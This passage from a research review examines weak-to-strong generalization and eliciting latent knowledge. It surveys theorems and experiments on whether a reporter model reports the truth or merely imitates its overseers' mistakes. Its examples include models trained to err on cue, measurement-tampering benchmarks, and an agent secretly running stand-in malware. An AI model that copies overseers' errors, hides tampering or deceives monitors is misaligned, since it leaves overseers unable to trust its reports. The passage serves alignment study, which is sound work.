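Theorists have since found other reasons why a student may not copy its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations gave the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularization, or stopping training early. It studies a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, trained until it fits all its labels. In a linear model, training on m labels can change the student's parameters in only m dimensions, so with too few labels the student cannot reproduce the teacher. With 200 labels and 1,000 parameters, for example, training can change the parameters in only 200 dimensions.

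A student can correct mistakes in its labels without being more capable than its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes a student that developers deliberately make weaker, for instance by training it for fewer steps. In the paper's linear setting, this limit keeps the student from learning some of the noise in the teacher's labels, so it can end up more accurate than the teacher.

The gain can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study two-layer networks with random features, where a wider network counts as stronger. For one class of target functions, and assuming that certain random quantities behave as if they were Gaussian, they find that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01.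 This matches a lower bound from earlier work, so no better scaling is possible in that setting. They also identify conditions under which the gain is smaller or absent.

Training for too long can undo a correction. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze a nonlinear student learning from a linear teacher. When data are abundant, the student corrects labels early in training, but its performance can get worse if training continues. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that learned a hard skill in pretraining and a teacher that can supply only an easier, task-specific skill. One step of training can teach the student the easier skill without losing the hard one, but too much training on the teacher's labels can make it forget the hard one. For a reporter, the easier skill might be answering in the overseer's terms and the hard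 one recognizing an attack through the transistors, in which case a small number of labels could be better than a large one.

Changing the mix of questions can also remove the gain. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider data with a majority and a minority group, such as cows in pastures and cows in deserts. The teacher learns from one dataset and labels another, and the minority's share can differ between the two. If the shares are equal, the student outperforms the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain shrinks as the squared difference between the shares grows. In the vault, if labelers learned from recordings in which one plan in a hundred involves tampering and then labeled a set in which one in three does, more labels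 from them might not help. Liu, Dong and Lei improved results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, select trustworthy labels before training the student.

### A student that predicts people well

These theorems would save the criterion only if the reporter could not represent the labelers' mistakes, or if training made it unlikely to do so. For Charikar and colleagues, the set of functions the reporter can learn would have to include the direct translator but not the human simulator. For Lang and colleagues, the human simulator would have to give different answers to neighboring inputs, and so not be robust. For Xue and colleagues, the reporter would have to lack a strong feature for what the labelers will wrongly believe.

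A model that predicts people well could probably copy their mistakes too. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call imitation saliency. Future superhuman models will probably have prominent representations of human behavior, while the large models in their experiments may have had no features useful for imitating a small one. Copying a small model's mistakes may therefore be much harder for a student than copying a person's. They also warn that their students' pretraining data already included examples of capable people performing these tasks. Knowledge beyond human level might be harder to elicit because no such examples exist.

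Training might still make the reporter disinclined to use a feature it has. In Xue and colleagues' formula, regularization makes a student learn only a fraction

λ / (λ + β)

of each pattern in its labels, where λ measures how strongly its principal features vary with the pattern and β is the effective strength of regularization. Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 1 for the truth. The student learns about 91% of that pattern. If λ is only 0.01 for the labelers' mistakes, it learns about 9% of them, but if λ is also 1, it learns 91% of them too. The assumption therefore becomes a claim about relative strength, which researchers could test on questions whose answers they know. A model trained largely on human writing has good reason to represent what people believe as strongly as what is true, especially where its training data record more of people's descriptions than of the events themselves.

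These theorems support Christiano's view that keeping a model ignorant of people would help, but the features that remain must still be able to express the truth in human terms.

Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes covers only agents that get the highest possible score on their labels, so it is consistent with the positive results. The students in this research do better than their teachers because something stops them from reaching that score on new inputs. If greater capability or longer training removes that obstacle, the student's answers will move closer to the labels and it will lose its advantage over the teacher.

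### Questions outside the bound

If P contains only easy questions with correct labels, the weak error is zero. Charikar and colleagues' theorem then guarantees only that the student's error on P is also zero, and both the translator and the simulator have zero error on P.

An overseer could include hard questions and let people label them as best they can. This would bring the training closer to the weak-to-strong setting, but the bound applies to the average over P and doesn't show which mistakes the student has corrected. Suppose the weak error is 0.030, with 0.020 from irregular mistakes that the student can't represent and 0.010 from hidden tampering. A student that represents what people believe about the tampered videos can correct all the irregular mistakes and none of those caused by tampering. Its disagreement with the labels is then 0.020 and its error is 0.010, as the theorem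 allows, but the thefts it misses are the ones that matter most.

A very low average error would be more informative. If hard questions make up a fraction π of P and the student's average error is e, its average error on the hard questions is at most e/π. With π = 0.01, the overseer would need e to be 0.0001 or less to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 on the hard questions. For any fixed e above zero, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee a low error on the hard questions as π approaches zero.

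Lang and colleagues prove an error bound for inputs that receive no label. The bound requires groups of unlabeled inputs to have enough neighbors with correct labels, and a proportionate number with wrong ones. The student must also be robust on most unlabeled inputs and fit its labels well. In the film-review test, the students misclassified at most 16% of the negative reviews and at most 29% of the positive reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled, although they had not trained on any of them.

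Of these results, this is the closest to what the criterion requires, since a hidden theft could be a neighbor of one that people caught. But the bound covers only thefts directly next to a labeled one. It doesn't extend along a series in which each theft is slightly better concealed than the last, unless someone proves a version that works through several steps. Lang and colleagues show that researchers can estimate expansion from a finite sample, but their method uses the true answers for that sample. Nobody has those answers for thefts that no overseer can detect, so the overseer would have to assume that the predictor places hidden thefts near the ones people can recognize.

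## What the experiments show

Almost all the experiments relevant to the criterion use the design mentioned earlier. The researcher hides the true answers, trains the reporter only on labels that a limited overseer could have produced, and then uses the hidden answers to score the reporter on the hard questions.

### Questions about French

Christiano proposed such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He imagined a language model that has learned to predict English and French sentences without a large set of translations. Its overseers can check its answers about French grammar with a textbook and about word meanings with a dictionary, but they can't tell whether a French writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it must have learned something about tone. Developers would train it to answer questions about grammar and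 definitions, and bilingual speakers would then grade its answers about tone.

Because the model already uses tone in its predictions, wrong answers about tone would suggest that it failed to report what it knew. But the model might also get them wrong because questions about tone are harder than questions about grammar. Christiano therefore suggested comparing two models on a single category, one trained with labels for that category and one trained without them. He was most interested in tests with only three to five categories, although networks usually generalize better from a large variety of examples. In the real problem he expected a few big steps, from questions that people answer quickly, to ones that need careful thought, to ones that careful people get wrong but a very thorough analysis would correct, and finally to ones that people never get right.

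He guessed that labels for two categories wouldn't be enough to get honest answers in the third, and that it would help to reward plausible answers there too. An overseer who can't judge the tone of a sentence can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about how its author feels. Enough such checks would leave only models that give honest answers about tone and models that give convincing made-up ones. Since the model already has to give honest answers about grammar and definitions, doing the same for tone might be the easiest thing to learn.

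Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A reader commenting on his post put the chance of a negative result above 80% and worried that rewarding plausibility would only hide the problem. Christiano pictured the reporters that pass every check as isolated points, one of which is truthful. The reader expected a continuous range of coherent reporters, from completely honest to often wrong. Christiano replied that a reporter can hardly stay coherent without understanding what the words mean to people. His reply gives a reason to expect a competent reporter, but that understanding would help a human simulator just as much as a direct translator.

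A model could do poorly on this test without imitating its labelers. Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to imitate them, and he thought generalization could fail for many other, more ordinary reasons. To distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, an experiment needs questions on which the labeler is predictably wrong, a model that can predict those mistakes, and a separate score for those questions. Average accuracy isn't enough because a model can correct its labeler's careless mistakes and still copy the systematic ones.

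### Small models as supervisors

For their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues used relatives of GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They scored each student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

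The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, the model had to answer yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense from 22 datasets. In the second, it had to give the best move in chess puzzles. In the third, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
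| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps between models | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Preferences | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences: roughly 10–20% more |

The confidence term lets a student contradict its labels. Let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes", w(x) the supervisor's, and f̂(x) the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss becomes

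(1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

where α rises during the early part of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for rounding so that half the answers in each batch came out as yes. That suits their datasets, which were roughly balanced. In a vault where one plan in a hundred involves tampering, the overseer would need to know that rate in order to set the cutoff, and usually wouldn't.

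The preference task can't distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator, because the correct answer is whatever the human rater preferred, which a perfect simulator would always give. The language and chess tasks have answers that don't depend on the supervisor, so researchers can at least check whether students copied its mistakes.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be repeating some of its errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student must have repeated at least 15 wrong answers, half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high after ordinary training, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the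 supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and five on the preference task, but they had to look at the hidden answers to find that point.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This suggests that more capable models are less likely to imitate whoever labels their data, which would support the criterion. But the students may have lacked features for imitating a small model, so Burns and colleagues also made the mistakes easier to predict.

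One experiment used a mid-sized model's representation of some science exam questions. The supervisor could use only part of this representation and the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the labels instead had random mistakes, at the same rate as the supervisor's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. This is the pattern one would expect from Xue and colleagues' theorem about mistakes that a student has no feature for.

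In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. Under ordinary training, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although results varied between tasks. This is the study's closest test of a model that knows exactly what its labeler will say, and the model almost always ended up no better than the labeler.

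How worrying this is depends on how hard imitation is in practice. The student could read the supervisor's answer in the prompt, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from a video. The experiment therefore gave imitation about the largest possible advantage. It is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning has no strong built-in bias toward the truth, but it doesn't show which reporter training would produce if simulation and translation were about equally difficult.

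The same study has a more encouraging result from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations without changing the model. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on some of the language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained the probe on correct ones. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels can therefore make correct answers easier to read from a model's activations, even if the model's own answers repeat some of the flaws. An overseer would still need correct labels of some kind to train the probe.

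### Easy training data and hard tests

In the SmartVault plan, people label only the easy questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested something close to this. They compared models that had trained on easy data, on hard data or on none, and scored all of them on hard questions:

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

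SGR stands for "supervision gap recovered". If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 66% after training on easy questions and 70% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 80%.

On four question sets, covering science, general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and multi-step reasoning, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. It was similar across model sizes. It sometimes began to fall when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. Easy data could work better than hard data if the same budget bought more easy examples, or if the hard examples had more labeling mistakes. Both conditions are likely in practice, because experts take longer to answer hard questions and still get some wrong.

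Burns and colleagues got a less favorable result with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test puzzles as a whole, often including ones rated up to 1500 or higher. But on the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so mistakes by the overseer can't explain this. One possible explanation is that the models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already use most of what they knew about hard positions, so there was little left to elicit. Another is that puzzles people find easy aren't always easy for a model.

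Neither study distinguishes a model that learned to answer as a knowledgeable person would from one that learned to report its own beliefs. Both would do well, because the labels were correct and nothing in the setup gave the model a mistaken labeler to imitate on the hard questions. The results do show that training on easy questions need not limit a model to answering easy questions. Hase and colleagues' models were mostly unlike the reporter that reasons only well enough for easy questions, at least on material of this kind.

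### Errors on cue and false measurements

Researchers can compare honest answers with imitation by creating the labeler's mistakes themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice. They then trained probes on the models' activations and tested whether a probe would find the right answer even when the model was about to give Bob's wrong one.

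The measure of each probe was its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' scores in truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. The probes worked especially well in the middle layers.

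This experiment does separate the reporters, because the researchers know both what Bob would say and what is true. It is the best evidence so far that a reporter trained on easy, correct labels can report a truth the model doesn't state. But the researchers taught the models Bob's mistakes through brief fine-tuning. A language model learns about human beliefs throughout pretraining, so human errors may appear earlier in the computation and more prominently than Bob's did. The probes were also never trained on Bob's labels where those labels differed from the truth.

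In the same year, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the problem of the fooled camera into a test for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements that should indicate whether some outcome occurred. In some examples the outcome occurred, and in others tampering made the measurements falsely indicate that it had. The researchers gave each detection method a model that could predict the measurements, along with labels for cases without tampering, and the method had to tell real successes from faked ones. A reporter that predicts the measurements would report success in both cases, so this test also distinguishes it from a reporter that says what happened. The methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

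### When another feature stands out more than truth

Labels on easy questions may fit several features of the data equally well, and methods that use no labels have even less to guide them. The feature a method finds then depends on which is most prominent to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which truth is not the only prominent feature.

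Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes on Llama 3.1, an open family of models from 2024. Some methods used no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, attaches "true" and then "false" to each statement and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder task. The researchers also combined the two approaches and tried averaging many different probes.

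The model had to say which of two solutions to a grade-school math problem was correct. In one version, the prompt also mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random and so gave no evidence about which was correct. Mentioning it still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, accuracy changed by no more than five points when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by no more than two when they changed the tense of one solution.

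The most harmful distraction was the belief of somebody in authority, which was also the distraction most like a human simulator's answer. The researchers made this belief statistically independent of the truth, so the experiment separates following the belief from finding the truth. However, the prompt stated the belief, as in Burns and colleagues' test with the supervisor's opinion, so the model didn't have to infer it.

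The effect was even clearer on a dataset of political statements from a fact-checking site. Each statement had a label for whether it was correct and an unrelated label for its political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method tracked leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, every method except the ensembles of one type of probe still tracked leaning more closely than correctness. Similarly, on a set of comments from news sites, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, almost all the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

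Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that salience explains these results. Their evidence that leaning is more salient than correctness is that most methods followed it, so salience is, for now, mainly a name for the pattern they observed. To predict which feature a new method will follow on new data, someone would have to measure salience separately and in advance. The findings are still useful for the criterion because they rule out the hope that truth is generally the most prominent thing for a training procedure to find, at least for these models and methods.

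Another test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences, an AI agent tried to carry out an ordinary task. In the malicious ones, it pretended to do so while downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Most real sequences would be safe, so the researchers varied the share of safe examples in the unlabeled training data. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that relied on this data had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't rely on it, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, though the smaller model could reach 0.75 with other methods and balanced data.

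Surprisingly, labels about the sizes of numbers helped to detect an attack, and the difference between the two models fits the view that larger models generalize better. But this is one test with two models, and the data contain a possible shortcut. A weaker AI model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that used only this clue would have an AUROC of about 0.79, since it would rank 58% of the safe sequences correctly and guess on the rest. The probe was not trained on that clue and may not have used it. The result would be more convincing if it held when the commands in both groups came from the same source.

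The researchers also mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer. A good reporter would be confident about the math and unsure about the judgments. Every method they tried scored below 60%, on a scale where higher is better and 50% means the method's confidence is spread equally over both. An overseer therefore couldn't use these methods' confidence to tell which questions the model could answer.

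Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or the confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues. Their results apply most directly to methods that read a model's activations or prompt it for an answer. Training the whole model might make it follow more closely the question it was asked.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Another approach is to improve the labels before the student trains on them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether each of the weak teacher's answers is correct from the teacher's activations at the end of the answer. They train it on questions with known answers, such as a general-knowledge exam, then apply it to new questions in the same format. The student trains only on the answers that the trust function rates most likely to be correct.

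The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the larger students. The chess students scored zero before training because of how the researchers ran the test.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
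| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering helped in every row, and in three of them the student scored within a point of one trained on correct labels. In chess, the Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, but the OLMo student did 13 points worse.

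The share of the gap a student recovers depends heavily on the baseline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor's accuracy. By the second measure, the Qwen3-14B student in the first row had recovered 78% of the gap before it saw any weak labels, because it was already much more accurate than its supervisor. A large recovered share can therefore reflect what a model would answer anyway more than what the labels elicited.

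When a student trained on imperfect labels beats one trained on correct labels, something other than label accuracy must explain the gain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues studied this in chess. The trust function tended to keep easier puzzles, so they compared its selection with unfiltered puzzles that had the same spread of difficulty. Difficulty explained part of the gain for smaller students but none of it for the largest ones. They also used a chess engine to compare the official solutions with the retained moves that the dataset marked as wrong, and the engine often rated the teacher's move higher. Only about 5% of the retained labels disagreed with the dataset, but replacing them with the official moves made the students slightly worse. So even the hidden answers in these experiments aren't always the best ones, and a student can be marked wrong for choosing a better move.

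The study measures the students' accuracy but not whether their remaining mistakes were their teacher's, so it can't separate a translator from a simulator. The method also moves part of the problem to the trust function, which has to detect when a label on a hard question is wrong. The trust function learned to do this from questions with known answers. It transferred well to other questions in the same format but poorly to a different format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the vault, overseers could train it on thefts they had caught, but it would then have to detect that their confident "yes" was mistaken in a case unlike any of those, and a trust function that could do this would itself be a good reporter.

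*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps all the labels but describes to the model how each one was produced. It tested this on political writing as well as the arithmetic task. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on articles from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the point of view in each prompt. At test time, they described the evaluation as unbiased, a description the model had not seen in training. A second AI model judged 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without descriptions. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the articles, the figure was 49.4%, so the benefit came from matching the descriptions to the articles, not from the additional text.

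But the original model, with no training on these articles, scored 82.0% under the same instruction. The descriptions limited the damage from biased data but didn't draw out anything the model wasn't already showing. The evaluator also missed no facts about even-handedness, so this experiment doesn't bear on the two reporters.

The arithmetic task separates whether a user's sum is correct from whether the evaluator will accept it. Average accuracy was 73.8% with descriptions of the evaluator, 51.5% without them, and 48.4% with shuffled ones. The untrained model scored 52.6%. A model of this kind can surely add two one-digit numbers, so most of its mistakes came from agreeing with the user. In most training runs, describing the evaluator stopped the model from doing this, though some of the evaluators in training already rewarded the honest answer.

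### Teaching honesty in general

If honesty is a general habit that a model can learn from other subjects, overseers might not need labels on the subject they care about. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) collected settings in which models say things they believe to be false, and compared ways of making them honest. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples of refusing to deceive were among the best methods. People can produce such examples without knowing the answers to any hard questions, so they are attractive as labels. However, the training countered a tendency to lie that these models already had, and a human simulator need not have that tendency.

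A negative result suggests caution in attributing a change of this kind to the truth of the labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on answers to questions such as whether a text's author was male or female, with true answers in some versions and false ones in others. The researchers then looked for changes in unrelated tests, including 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The model changed in the same way whether the answers had been true or false. If the researchers had trained only on true answers, they might have concluded that the truth of the labels caused the change. Few of the experiments above include a comparison with false labels, though adding one would take little work.

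### Answers that people already knew

The hidden answers in these experiments came from people or from datasets people made, with the partial exception of those from the chess engine. The hard questions are therefore hard for the pretend overseer but not for everyone, which affects the results in at least two ways.

In these experiments, the truth and an expert's opinion coincide. A student that answers a hard science question correctly may be reporting what it takes to be true or predicting what a scientist would say. These two kinds of student would give different answers where no scientist knows the truth, and the accuracy figures don't show which kind was trained. Mallen and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by giving the model a specific person to disagree with, but people still know the correct answers in their tests.

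The other is that the model may have read the answers, or honest discussion of similar questions, in its pretraining data. Christiano raised this worry about his own proposal. He thought ordinary text contains many honest answers to questions about French but few convincing inventions, so a model might come to answer honestly more easily about French than about a subject nobody has written about. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about their own tasks.

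"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes one experiment on networks that had never seen people express the knowledge being tested. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs to train probes on two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the probes reached 60.7% and 64.2%. Probes trained on correct labels reached 63.7% and 74.9%, so the AlexNet-trained probes recovered 57.8% and 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy possible with correct labels. Weak labels can evidently draw out knowledge that a network never saw anyone express. But networks trained only on photographs had no reason to learn how AlexNet goes wrong, so the probes were unlikely to imitate its errors in this setting.

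Christiano suggested games as a better test. A model could learn to play StarCraft without reading anything about it, and then learn to explain to a person what was happening. Each player sees only part of the map, but the game's software records all of it. People who watched what one player could see would label the easy questions, and the software's record would be used to score the model's answers about where the opponent's hidden army probably was. The model would also have to be good at predicting what those people would say, or truthful reporting would again be too easy to train. Developers would therefore have to train it on human language and judgments while keeping every discussion of StarCraft out of the text.
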